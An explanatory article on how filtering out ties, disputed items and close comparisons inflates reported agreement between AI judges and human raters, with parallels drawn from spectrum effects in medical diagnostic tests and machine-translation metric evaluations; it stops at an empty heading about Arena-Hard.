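# How filtering to easy cases inflates reported agreement between AI and human judges

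## What an agreement rate measures and how leaving cases out changes it

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems. Researchers also call this practice LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use AI judges for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether a chatbot's reply was helpful, whether a summary left out something important, or whether a response broke a safety policy. People can answer these questions too, but human judging is slow and costs money, and testing a single new model can take many thousands of judgments.

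Before they rely on an AI judge, developers usually ask people to rate a sample of the same outputs. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the human and AI verdicts match. It depends as much on which items are in the sample as on the judge. Many studies leave out ties, disputed items, close comparisons or cases on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so their agreement rates describe an easier set of cases than the judge will handle in use.

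### How developers check an AI judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using a language model as a judge and described its forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In either form, the judge's instructions can include a worked solution, which helps with mathematics. Many safety evaluations use a simpler pass/fail format, in which the judge decides only whether an output has some property, such as toxicity.

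*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators check an AI judge against people. Several people rate each item in a set, and the evaluators merge the ratings for each item into a single reference label, then score the judge against it. If two of three people rate a reply toxic and the third rates it not toxic, a majority rule makes the reference label "toxic" and discards the dissenting vote.

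High agreement with human judges is used to justify letting AI judges score a great deal of work unsupervised. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for scientific discovery and compares its AI judges with five experts on a sample of 135 submissions. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the paper treats this as support for scoring the whole benchmark by machine. Commercial developers reason in the same way. In *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), Collot, Fraser and colleagues, most of them at Meta, note that developers directly use judges' measurements when deciding whether to release a model.

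### Chance, coverage and two kinds of error

Medicine has used these statistics for longer, and Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a small hypothetical case. Two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and give the same verdict on 17, an agreement rate of 85%. One of them calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Had each handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the traces. This is chance agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the observed figure rises above it:

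κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on the number of options. Random guessing between two equally likely options produces a match half the time, and adding "tie" as an equally likely third option lowers that to a third.

Agreement can be high even when kappa is close to zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of 0.067. Nearly every item was labeled "correct", and two people who each mark about 96% of items correct will agree on about 92% of all items by chance. The paper also gives an adjusted kappa of 0.853, which fixes chance agreement at 50%. Neither kappa shows whether the annotators would reliably spot an incorrect item,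 because the sample contained so few.

Sensitivity and specificity show the direction of disagreement between a judge and people, which an agreement rate does not. Here, sensitivity is the share of the answers people accepted that the judge also accepted, and specificity is the share of the answers people rejected that the judge also rejected. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, found 88.3% agreement between its AI judge and human raters. The raters accepted 72.0% of all answers, and both they and the judge accepted 61.2%, which gives a sensitivity of 85% (61.2/72.0). The raters rejected 28.0%, and both rejected 27.1%, which gives a specificity of 97% (27.1/28.0). Most of the disagreement therefore came from the judge rejecting answers that the raters accepted.

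Coverage is the share of all eligible items that the reported figure includes. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a system in which an AI judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough. The system guarantees over 80% agreement with people at almost 80% coverage, which means that roughly 80 of every 100 comparisons receive a verdict and the guarantee applies only to those.

All of these numbers depend on the cases as well as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators when validating medical concepts, but 0.24 on altered versions of the concepts.

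### Hard, ambiguous, rare and high-stakes items

People often use "difficult" to describe four different properties of a case, and a case can have any one of them without the others.

A hard item has a right answer that is difficult to find. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then among the strongest models, a school exercise about the total price of ten books. GPT-4 worked out the correct total of $280 when asked the question separately, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295. The exercise is unambiguous, common and low-stakes. In a test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. When its instructions included a solution it had worked out beforehand, it did so in 3 of 20. Difficulty in this sense depends on the judge, and the same questions would be easy for current models.

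An ambiguous item is one on which competent people applying the same criteria can defensibly differ. For example, a judge might have to choose the more helpful of two answers to a request for a pancake recipe, one brief and one with tips for every step. The request is ordinary, both answers are easy to read and check, and a poor choice does little harm, but some cooks want brevity and others want the tips. Guerdan and colleagues point out that such an item may have more than one correct rating. A better judge will not remove this disagreement, and part of the mismatch with the reference label is not error.

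Rarity describes only how often a case occurs, so a rare case can be easy to judge and harmless. If a chatbot answers an English question in Portuguese once in ten thousand conversations, anyone can see the fault and nobody is hurt. The problem with rare cases is statistical. Vanbelle and colleagues show that overall agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positive and on negative cases, so the negatives dominate it when positives are scarce. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. The judge that was right 90% of the time caught 47 of the violations, while the judge that was right only 85% of the time caught 63.

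An item is high-stakes if a wrong verdict on it could do serious harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for contexts in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. A chatbot's answer about the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is an example. The question is routine and the leaflet in the packet answers it, but a judge that approves a wrong dose may contribute to an injury.

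In real data, these properties overlap to some degree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three annotators make each scoring decision about students' conversations and treated a two-to-one split as a sign of ambiguity. Split decisions took nearly one standard deviation longer, but the correlation between disagreement and response time was only 0.32. Some unanimous decisions were slow and some split ones were quick. It would be equally unsafe to assume, without measuring, that the ambiguous cases in a given application are the dangerous ones.

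### Where easy cases get selected

Selection can begin when researchers write or sample the items. McKenzie and colleagues trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to flag high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o labelled the data by scoring each conversation from 1 to 10 for its stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers then discarded every conversation with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, from the evaluation data as well as the training data. They wanted unambiguous labels, which is a fair aim when training a classifier. But in the monitoring system they propose, the probe passes the cases it is unsure about to a larger model, and many of those could resemble the conversations missing from the test. (The labels came from GPT-4o, with manual checks on subsets, so this is an example of the sampling step and says little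 about agreement with people.)

Researchers can also leave cases out after collecting the human ratings. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) discarded items whose factuality label the annotators disputed. It then removed about 14% of the 898 items that had survived the early filters, because three annotators had given them three different labels. In pairwise studies, the usual way to do this is to drop every item that people called a tie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) do this in *Reliability without Validity* when calculating agreement rates for all 21 judges they evaluate.

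Whether it is reasonable to delete disputed items depends on why people disagreed. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes annotators' failure to follow instructions from unclear instructions, items with too little information to decide, and questions that depend on personal values. Deleting disputed items improves the reference labels by removing careless errors, but it also removes ambiguous items, which will keep appearing after the study ends. Several researchers interviewed for the paper believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still had to produce one label for each.

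Language models sometimes reverse a verdict when the two answers swap places, so a researcher can also filter by asking twice and keeping only the verdicts that hold in both orders. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of AI judges compared attributes of two responses. On items where both judges' overall preference matched the reference label, they agreed on 79% of comparisons made in a single order. Keeping only order-stable verdicts raised this to 92%, at a coverage of 32%. Where the two judges preferred opposite responses, they agreed on 70% of attribute comparisons before filtering, and the same filter left a coverage of only 22%. These figures measure agreement between AI judges, so they do not show how much the filter would raise agreement with people. Leaving out cases where a judge abstains works in the same way, although *Trust or Escalate* reports coverage beside the agreement rate and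 sends the undecided cases to stronger models.

Finally, the agreement rate depends on which systems are compared. When one chatbot is much better than the other, its answer is often plainly better, and almost any rater will pick it. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the compared models widened. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is comparing systems with a narrow gap, where agreement was closer to 70%.

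### The arithmetic of a filtered figure

One formula covers all these routes. Divide the cases into strata, groups such as clear and ambiguous, and let *p* be a stratum's share of all cases, *r* the share of the stratum that the study keeps, and *a* the agreement rate within it. Then:

filtered agreement = Σ p·r·a / Σ p·r

Suppose that 60% of cases are clear, with 95% agreement, and 40% are ambiguous, with 60% agreement. Agreement across all cases is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81%. If a study keeps every clear case but only a quarter of the ambiguous ones, and agreement on those is still 60%, it reports (0.57 + 0.06) / (0.60 + 0.10) = 90% with the same judge and the same verdicts. The denominator is the coverage, the share of all cases kept, which here is 70%.

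Suppose next that the developer uses the judge to help with a queue of cases escalated because routine checks could not settle them, and that 80% of the queue is ambiguous. Agreement on this queue is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 67%.

| Set of cases | Ambiguous share | Agreement rate | Kappa, if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Cases kept by the study | 14% | 90% | 0.80 |
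| Escalated queue | 80% | 67% | 0.34 |

Kappa changes with the agreement rate, so correcting for chance doesn't correct for selection. Medical researchers, who encountered the problem earlier in diagnostic tests, call this kind of change a spectrum effect.

Filtered agreement minus full agreement equals the covariance of *r* and *a* across the strata, divided by the coverage. In the example this is 0.063 / 0.70, or 9 percentage points. Losing a third of the items at random therefore introduces no bias, while losing the same number from the stratum with the lowest agreement can introduce a good deal. The formula assumes that the ambiguous items a study keeps are typical of ambiguous items generally. If the filter keeps the least ambiguous of them, the reported agreement will be even higher.

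If a study reports its coverage, the share of cases it kept, a reader can calculate limits on the agreement rate for all cases, even without knowing the strata. For example, if a study reports 90% agreement at 70% coverage, matches among the kept cases make up 63% of all cases. The missing 30% could all be mismatches or all be matches, so agreement across all cases must be between 63% and 93%, a range the reader couldn't calculate without knowing the coverage.

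The shares and rates in this example are invented, and other values could make the gap very small or very large. Measuring the gap in practice requires studies that report results both with and without the excluded cases. Such studies can also help show whether the gap occurs in the cases that matter for oversight, where a person or a stronger system most needs to know how far to trust the judge.

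## Medical tests that looked better in their first studies than in practice

Doctors had this problem with blood tests and scans decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. A new test would perform very well in its first studies and hospitals would start using it, but later studies would show it was much less accurate. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many promising tests had proved to have no value.

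Ransohoff and Feinstein identified two faults that can make a test look better than it is. Researchers may study too narrow a range of people with the disease or of people without it. They may also fail to keep the test separate from the diagnosis, for instance by letting the doctor who makes the final diagnosis see the test result. An evaluation of an AI judge would have the same fault if the human raters saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that avoiding these faults might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two tests that later disappointed doctors. One was the nitroblue tetrazolium test, which uses a dye to look for signs of bacterial infection in white blood cells. The other was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), which researchers hoped would detect bowel cancer.

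### The early and later figures for CEA

CEA is a protein that the gut produces before birth and that bowel tumours often produce again. In 1969, Phil Gold's group in Montreal reported finding it in the blood of 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%. The group found no false positives among healthy people or patients with diseases of other organ systems.

LeBel, Deodhar and Brown tried the test at the Cleveland Clinic and reported the results in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (1972). Using Gold's method and main reagents, they detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. Part of the shortfall was technical, and after they modified the method and obtained a better antiserum, they detected 46 of 56 (82%). But the improved test was also positive in 28 of 38 patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis,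 which all inflame the bowel, and none of these patients had any sign of cancer under the microscope.

The specificity of the test therefore depended on who the patients without cancer were. It was 86% among the 14 healthy people in the Cleveland study and 26% among the 38 patients with inflamed bowels. A doctor investigating bowel symptoms sees many patients with inflamed bowels and needs a test that can tell them from cancer patients.

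A difference between the two laboratories doesn't explain these false alarms. Both laboratories independently tested 21 of the same blood samples, six from patients with colitis or ileitis and no cancer. The Montreal laboratory found CEA in all six. The severity of the patients' illness may have mattered more. Another team had found CEA in only one of 41 colitis patients, and that patient turned out to have cancer as well. LeBel and colleagues pointed out that most of that team's patients were outpatients, while their own were extremely ill and needed surgery.

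Sensitivity varied too. Jubert, Talbott and Maycroft (1978), in *Characteristics of adenocarcinomas of the colorectum with low levels of preoperative plasma* CEA, found raised levels before surgery in only 58% of 97 patients with colorectal cancer. The patients with normal levels were more likely to have tumours at the earliest stage, which are the ones a screening programme most needs to find. (The evidence on this was mixed, since the Cleveland doctors saw no link between a tumour's stage and the CEA level.)

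In 1980, the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel to assess the test's uses. The panel's report, *CEA (Carcinoembryonic Antigen)* (Goldenberg, Neville and colleagues, 1981), concluded that the test could not distinguish localised cancers from benign disease and advised against using it to screen people without symptoms. The panel put the share of patients with inflammatory disorders who had raised CEA at 15–20%, far below the Cleveland figure, though it used a different assay with a higher cut-off and considered a wider range of disorders. It also found that, after surgery for colorectal cancer, regular CEA measurements were the best non-invasive way then available to detect that the disease had returned and spread. Doctors already knew that these patients had had cancer, and could compare each new reading with the patient's earlier ones.

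### Why borderline cases produce most of the errors

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the choice of patients changes a test's measured accuracy. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but people's true levels range from well below that line to well above it. No measurement is exact, so a reading can fall on the wrong side of the line, and this is much more likely when the person's true level is close to it.

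Suppose that errors in measuring glucose follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L (an invented figure). For a patient whose true level is 9.0, the reading will fall below 7.0 only if the error is at least four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 tests. For a patient at 7.2, an error of 0.4 standard deviations is enough, and the test will miss the disease 34% of the time. In general:

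chance of a correct result = Φ(|x − c| / σ)

Here *x* is the patient's true level, *c* is the cut-off and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Sensitivity is the average of this chance over everyone with the disease, and specificity is the average over everyone without it. If half of a study's diabetic patients have a true level of 7.2 and half have 9.0, the sensitivity is 83%. If the researchers recruit only the second group, the same test has a sensitivity of practically 100%.

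Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with whole populations. In one simulation, people's true values formed a single bell curve, so many were close to the cut-off. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%. In another, the values formed two humps with few people in between, as might happen if researchers recruited patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from the community. Sensitivity was then 98% and specificity was 99%, again with 20% having the disease.

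Among 1,000 people, those figures mean 70 wrong results in the first population and 12 in the second. Agreement between the test and the true diagnosis rises from 93% to 98.8%, and Cohen's kappa rises from 0.79 to 0.96. A reader who saw only these numbers would probably attribute the improvement to the test rather than to the difference in patients.

A change of patients can also move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. In the single-curve simulation, shifting the whole population towards better health made the disease rarer, lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. This happened because most people who still had the disease were only just over the threshold for it, while most of the others were far below it. For the same reason, a test developed on hospital patients will typically miss a larger share of cases when family doctors use it, but wrongly flag a smaller share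 of people without the disease.

The consequences for a single decision can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. The doctor finds two studies of the test. One compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other tested a cross-section of the general population and reported 72% and 92%. For every 1,000 patients, 100 of them infected, the two studies predict the following:

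| Study the doctor relies on | Infections found | Infections missed | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clinic groups | 97 | 3 | 27 | 78% |
| General population | 72 | 28 | 72 | 50% |

A doctor who trusts the clinic study would see a positive result as a good reason to prescribe antibiotics, but according to the population study, half of the patients who test positive have no bacterial infection. Adjusting for how common the disease is would not have prevented this error, because both calculations already use the correct prevalence of 10%. The error comes from the clinic study's sensitivity and specificity, which were measured on patients unlike the ones the doctor tests.

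### How large the inflation is

The most direct way to measure the effect is to keep the test and the data the same and change only which patients count. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) does this for a blood test that detects acute heart failure in emergency patients who are short of breath. Among 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, the specificity was 76%. These included 72 people with a chronically weak heart who were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their readings averaged 346, against 110 for the others, and the cut-off was 100. Excluding these 72 people, 9% of the patients without acute heart failure, would have raised specificity to about 82% and removed roughly 30% of the false alarms.

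Researchers usually have to compare different studies instead. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* (Leeflang, Ang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed blood tests for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. In studies with healthy controls, the tests gave false alarms for about 5 of every 100 people without the disease (a specificity of around 95%). In cross-sectional studies, which tested patients whom doctors suspected of having Lyme disease, the figure was about 20 of every 100 (a specificity of around 80%). Using ill people as controls did not necessarily fix the problem. In studies of the rash that marks early Lyme disease, results were similar whether the controls were healthy or had other illnesses known to confuse the test.

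Researchers compare the effect across many kinds of test using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. Raising both figures to about 87% would triple the ratio to 48.

In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs, which recruit patients and controls separately, overestimated performance about threefold compared with cohort designs, which recruit everyone from one population (reported in Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 2021).

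Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those of cohort studies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with either very large inflation or none. Only five studies used this design, and they covered two clinical questions. The inflation was large for a test for a bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol dependence. Other case-control designs showed almost no inflation on average, with odds ratios 1.1 times as high as those of cohort studies (0.4 to 3.4).

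The intervals are wide partly because Rutjes and colleagues allowed the effect of a study's design to differ from one medical question to another, whereas Lijmer's team assumed a common effect. The newer assumption is more realistic, and it gives less reason to treat the threefold figure as a constant for correcting other studies.

They have firmer evidence on a less extreme kind of selection, in which researchers choose which eligible patients to include instead of enrolling consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible who arrives during a set period. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1) as those that did. Kohn and colleagues give an example from bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies that enrolled patients when it was convenient (146 in total) found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%.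 A third study, which enrolled 183 consecutive patients, including those with unclear scans, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

Selection can also make a test look worse than it is. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies of patients referred for the test by a doctor had half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that recruited patients by symptoms (ratio 0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9). They suggest that patients who obviously have the disease may skip the test and go straight to treatment, while doctors never refer those who obviously don't have it. The referred patients are then mostly the uncertain ones. Cases escalated to an AI judge would be selected in a similar way.

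In some fields, the design makes little difference. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of an automated test that checks spinal samples for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Sensitivity was 77% and specificity close to 100%. When they excluded the four studies with separate control groups, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 99%. One likely reason is that people without tuberculosis have none of the bacterium's DNA, so few controls are borderline cases. With only five studies left, however, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the design could still have a sizeable effect in either direction.

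### Bias or ordinary variation

Mulherin and Miller (2002) questioned the name "spectrum bias" and proposed "spectrum effect" instead, because a test can truly perform differently in different groups of patients. On this view, a figure from a narrow group is valid for that group, and researchers should analyse the variation. They can do this with logistic regression, which estimates how several patient characteristics affect the chance of a correct result. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer "spectrum effect".

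An exercise test for coronary artery disease, which they cite from earlier work by Moons and colleagues, supports the argument. Among people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it. Among people with higher blood pressure, it was only 3.8 times as likely. If a patient had a 50% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 94% in the first group and 79% in the second. A doctor who knows the patient's blood pressure would find these separate figures more useful than an average of the two.

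The argument works only if the study included the groups in question. Researchers who recruited only very sick and very healthy people have no borderline patients to analyse, and no statistical model can supply them. Readers also need to know who took part, because a figure that is correct for easy cases can mislead a doctor who applies it to other patients. For this reason, STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic studies, lists the distribution of disease severity among the items to report.

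Easy cases are still a reasonable place to start. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of AI systems that read medical images typically begin with case-control studies, which are convenient and make it simpler to establish a reference standard. A system that cannot tell severe disease from good health is not worth testing further. Kohn and colleagues argue that a poor result is believable when the study's design favors the test. If specificity is low even with healthy medical students as controls, low specificity will be a serious problem among real patients. A good result on easy cases is much less informative, because many tests that later fail can achieve one.

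### How far the comparison with judging text goes

The same mechanism applies to AI judges. A judge's errors are more likely to change the verdict when two chatbot answers are close in quality, which would explain why Zheng and colleagues found the lowest agreement when the models being compared were closely matched. Deleting disputed items also closely resembles excluding patients whose diagnosis remains uncertain, for example because the pathologists disagreed. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, warn that excluding these patients tends to make sensitivity and specificity too high.

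The comparison with medical tests is weaker for ambiguous items, because there may be no further evidence to determine the reference label. A doctor who is unsure about a lump can order a biopsy or wait to see whether it grows. Many hard items in AI evaluation can be settled in a similar way, by running the program, checking the proof or looking up the maximum dose. As in medicine, a study that drops these items loses cases on which the judge could have been shown right or wrong.

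Medical reference standards are imperfect too, and their errors can make a test look better or worse than it is. Ye and colleagues recalculated accuracy using only studies that had checked the DNA test against bacterial culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from the sample. Specificity fell from nearly 100% to 62%. Culture often fails to detect spinal tuberculosis because the samples contain few bacteria, so many of the apparent false alarms were probably real infections.

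With whooping cough, an imperfect reference had the opposite effect. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that used several tests together to identify 27 patients with the infection. A DNA test detected 10 of them, a sensitivity of 37%. Culture detected only eight, five of whom also tested positive on the DNA test. If culture had been the only reference, the DNA test's sensitivity would have appeared to be 62.5%, because the two methods tended to miss the same patients. Human raters and AI judges may also share weaknesses, such as a preference for long, confident answers. If they do, they will sometimes agree on the wrong verdict, which will raise the agreement rate.

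In these examples, a diagnosis could be factually wrong because each patient either had the infection or did not. Ambiguous items are more like psychiatric diagnoses. For inherently subjective diagnoses, Newman and Kohn advise researchers to ask which decision the test should inform, and then to look for whatever predicts how patients respond to treatment. An evaluator could similarly check whether people are more likely to finish their task when they receive the answers an AI judge prefers. For the pancake recipe, though, this would show only which answer suited a particular cook, and collecting more results would not produce a single correct label.

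## Machine translation and model rankings: comparing only systems that clearly differ

Machine translation researchers were checking automatic judges of text, which they call metrics, against people long before language models were used as judges. The best-known metric is BLEU, published in 2002, which counts how many short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human translation of the same text. Since the late 2000s, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition in which research groups submit metrics and the organisers measure how well each one matches human ratings.

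### Crediting a metric for ranking whole systems

WMT's organisers test metrics at two levels. At the segment level, they test how well a metric scores individual sentences or paragraphs. At the system level, they average a metric's scores over everything a translation system produced, and credit the metric if it ranks the systems as people do. In 2019, people rated translations on a slider from 0 to 100, and most systems received about 1,500 to 2,500 ratings. The organisers calculated Pearson's correlation between the metric's scores and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

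Averaging makes the system-level task much easier. Suppose a metric prefers the better system's translation on only 55% of sentences. If its errors are independent, the better system will still win most of 1,000 sentences about 99.9% of the time. A metric can therefore rank systems almost perfectly while its verdicts on single sentences are barely better than guesses. (Errors that always favour the same system don't average out.)

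### How one bad system can raise the correlation

WMT typically has only 10 to 15 systems for each pair of languages, so a single very bad one can dominate the result. Suppose that nine systems' metric scores have no correlation at all with their human scores. Now add a tenth system that is *d* standard deviations below the average of the nine on both. The correlation across all ten is:

r = d² / (10 + d²)

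The correlation is 0.71 if *d* is 5 and 0.91 if *d* is 10, even though the metric has only separated one terrible system from the rest.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 data. They removed systems whose human scores were unusually far from the median and recalculated the correlations. They ignored the metrics' scores when choosing which systems to remove, since a system that stands out only because a metric misjudged it is evidence about that metric. The table gives some of their results. ESIM is a neural network that compares a system's translation with a human translation, and YiSi-2 compares the system's translation with the original text.

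| Languages | Metric | Systems, before and after | Correlation, all systems | Correlation, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | ESIM | 22, 20 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 22, 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian to English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

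For English to German, YiSi-2's correlation with human judgments came entirely from two bad systems. Those systems also made BLEU look almost as good as ESIM. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. Most metrics scored the Gujarati outlier too high, so removing it raised their correlations. Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

The organisers of the 2019 competition had already tried keeping only the best systems. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human scores fell as they narrowed the group, and with only the top four systems it was close to zero or negative. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in small groups of mediocre and bad systems, so the fall is not good evidence that metrics fail on good translations in particular. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores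 was −1 on the top four systems and 1 on those ranked second to fifth, although the two groups share three systems. When four systems are nearly equal, how people rank them depends partly on chance, so some of the drop is noise and the rest probably comes from how close the systems are.

Researchers usually want to know whether one system is better than another, so Mathur and colleagues also checked 1,362 pairs of systems. Published papers mostly reported BLEU gains of 1 to 2 points, but people saw a real improvement in only about half of the pairs with gains of that size. Even when BLEU scores differed by 3 to 5 points, people found about a quarter of the pairs similar in quality.

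### The 25-point rule

At the segment level, WMT removed close comparisons by rule from 2017 to 2020. In 2017, the organisers thought a translation needed at least 15 human ratings for a reliable score, and for five language pairs they had too few (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017, *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*). They instead compared two translations of the same sentence and counted the one with the higher rating as the winner. If the ratings were within 25 points of each other, they dropped the comparison, because the raters might have considered the two translations equally good. They chose 25 because the rating slider had marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

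The rule removed 48,130 of the 91,140 pairs in 2017, or 53%. By 2020 it covered all 18 language pairs, and it removed 67% of 832,868 pairs, based on the counts in Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*. The share removed ranged from 52% for Tamil to English to 83% for English to Chinese. That year the organisers also applied the rule to whole documents, each scored by the average rating of its sentences, and this removed 79% of the pairs.

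WMT scored each metric on the remaining pairs with a version of Kendall's tau:

τ = (matches − mismatches) / (matches + mismatches)

If the metric never gives a tie, its agreement rate is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.6 means 80% agreement. If that figure comes from only 33% of pairs, agreement across all pairs could be anywhere from about 27% to 93%, even if every dropped pair had a true winner.

The organisers had a good reason for the rule. When each translation has only one or two ratings, a difference of 10 points may mean that one rater was stricter, and testing a metric against such a label would lower its score because of the rater's inconsistency. But some of the dropped translations really were close in quality, and a single pair of ratings can't show which. The resulting figure describes how well a metric detects large differences.

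WMT later abandoned the rule. In 2021, it made experts' annotations of translation errors the main reference. Rankings derived from slider ratings remained only as a secondary evaluation, according to WMT's *Shared Task* (2021). Since 2023, metrics have earned credit at the segment level for scoring two translations as tied when people did. Because metrics use different scales, the organisers set a separate threshold for each one and count any smaller difference in scores as a tie.

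The system-level measure changed too, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts. Pairwise accuracy, proposed in 2021, is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. It treats a near-tie and a huge gap alike, so in 2024 WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which uses statistical significance. For each pair, a test on the human ratings gives a p-value for the claim that the first system is better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. The metric's credit for that pair is:

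credit = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

If the human p-value is 0.45, people can hardly separate the two systems. A metric with a p-value of 0.55 slightly favors the other system but still scores 0.90, while a metric with a p-value of 0.01, which strongly favors one system, scores only 0.56. Close pairs stay in the calculation, and overconfidence about them lowers a metric's score.

WMT used both newer measures in 2025, but it also selected cases before people rated them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, which avoided paying raters to score nearly identical translations. The organisers had also chosen source texts that were difficult to translate, which may have made judging harder. Strong language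 models ranked first at the system level that year. At the segment level, they ranked below three older metrics that compare a translation with a human one, which surprised the organisers.

WMT (2026) added a task in which an automatic judge must decide whether each translated segment is free of errors and could be published without human review. The judge must answer yes or no for every segment in the test set, including borderline ones.

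### Summaries of similar quality

Researchers found the same problem in automatic summarization. In 2019, Maxime Peyrard found that metrics that behave alike on summaries of ordinary quality disagree strongly on high-scoring ones. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found that the metrics disagreed within any narrow range of scores, including among bad summaries. They suggest that summaries in a narrow range are hard to rank because they resemble each other. Both studies compared metrics with one another, so they don't show which metric people would agree with.

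A standard formula shows how much a narrow range can matter. Suppose a metric has a correlation of *r* with people over the full range, and *k* is the spread of human scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the full range. If the metric's typical error stays the same, its correlation in the narrower group is:

r′ = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

A correlation of 0.90 over the full range falls to 0.46 in a group with a quarter of the spread. The metric is as accurate as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

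### How Arena-Hard counts agreement

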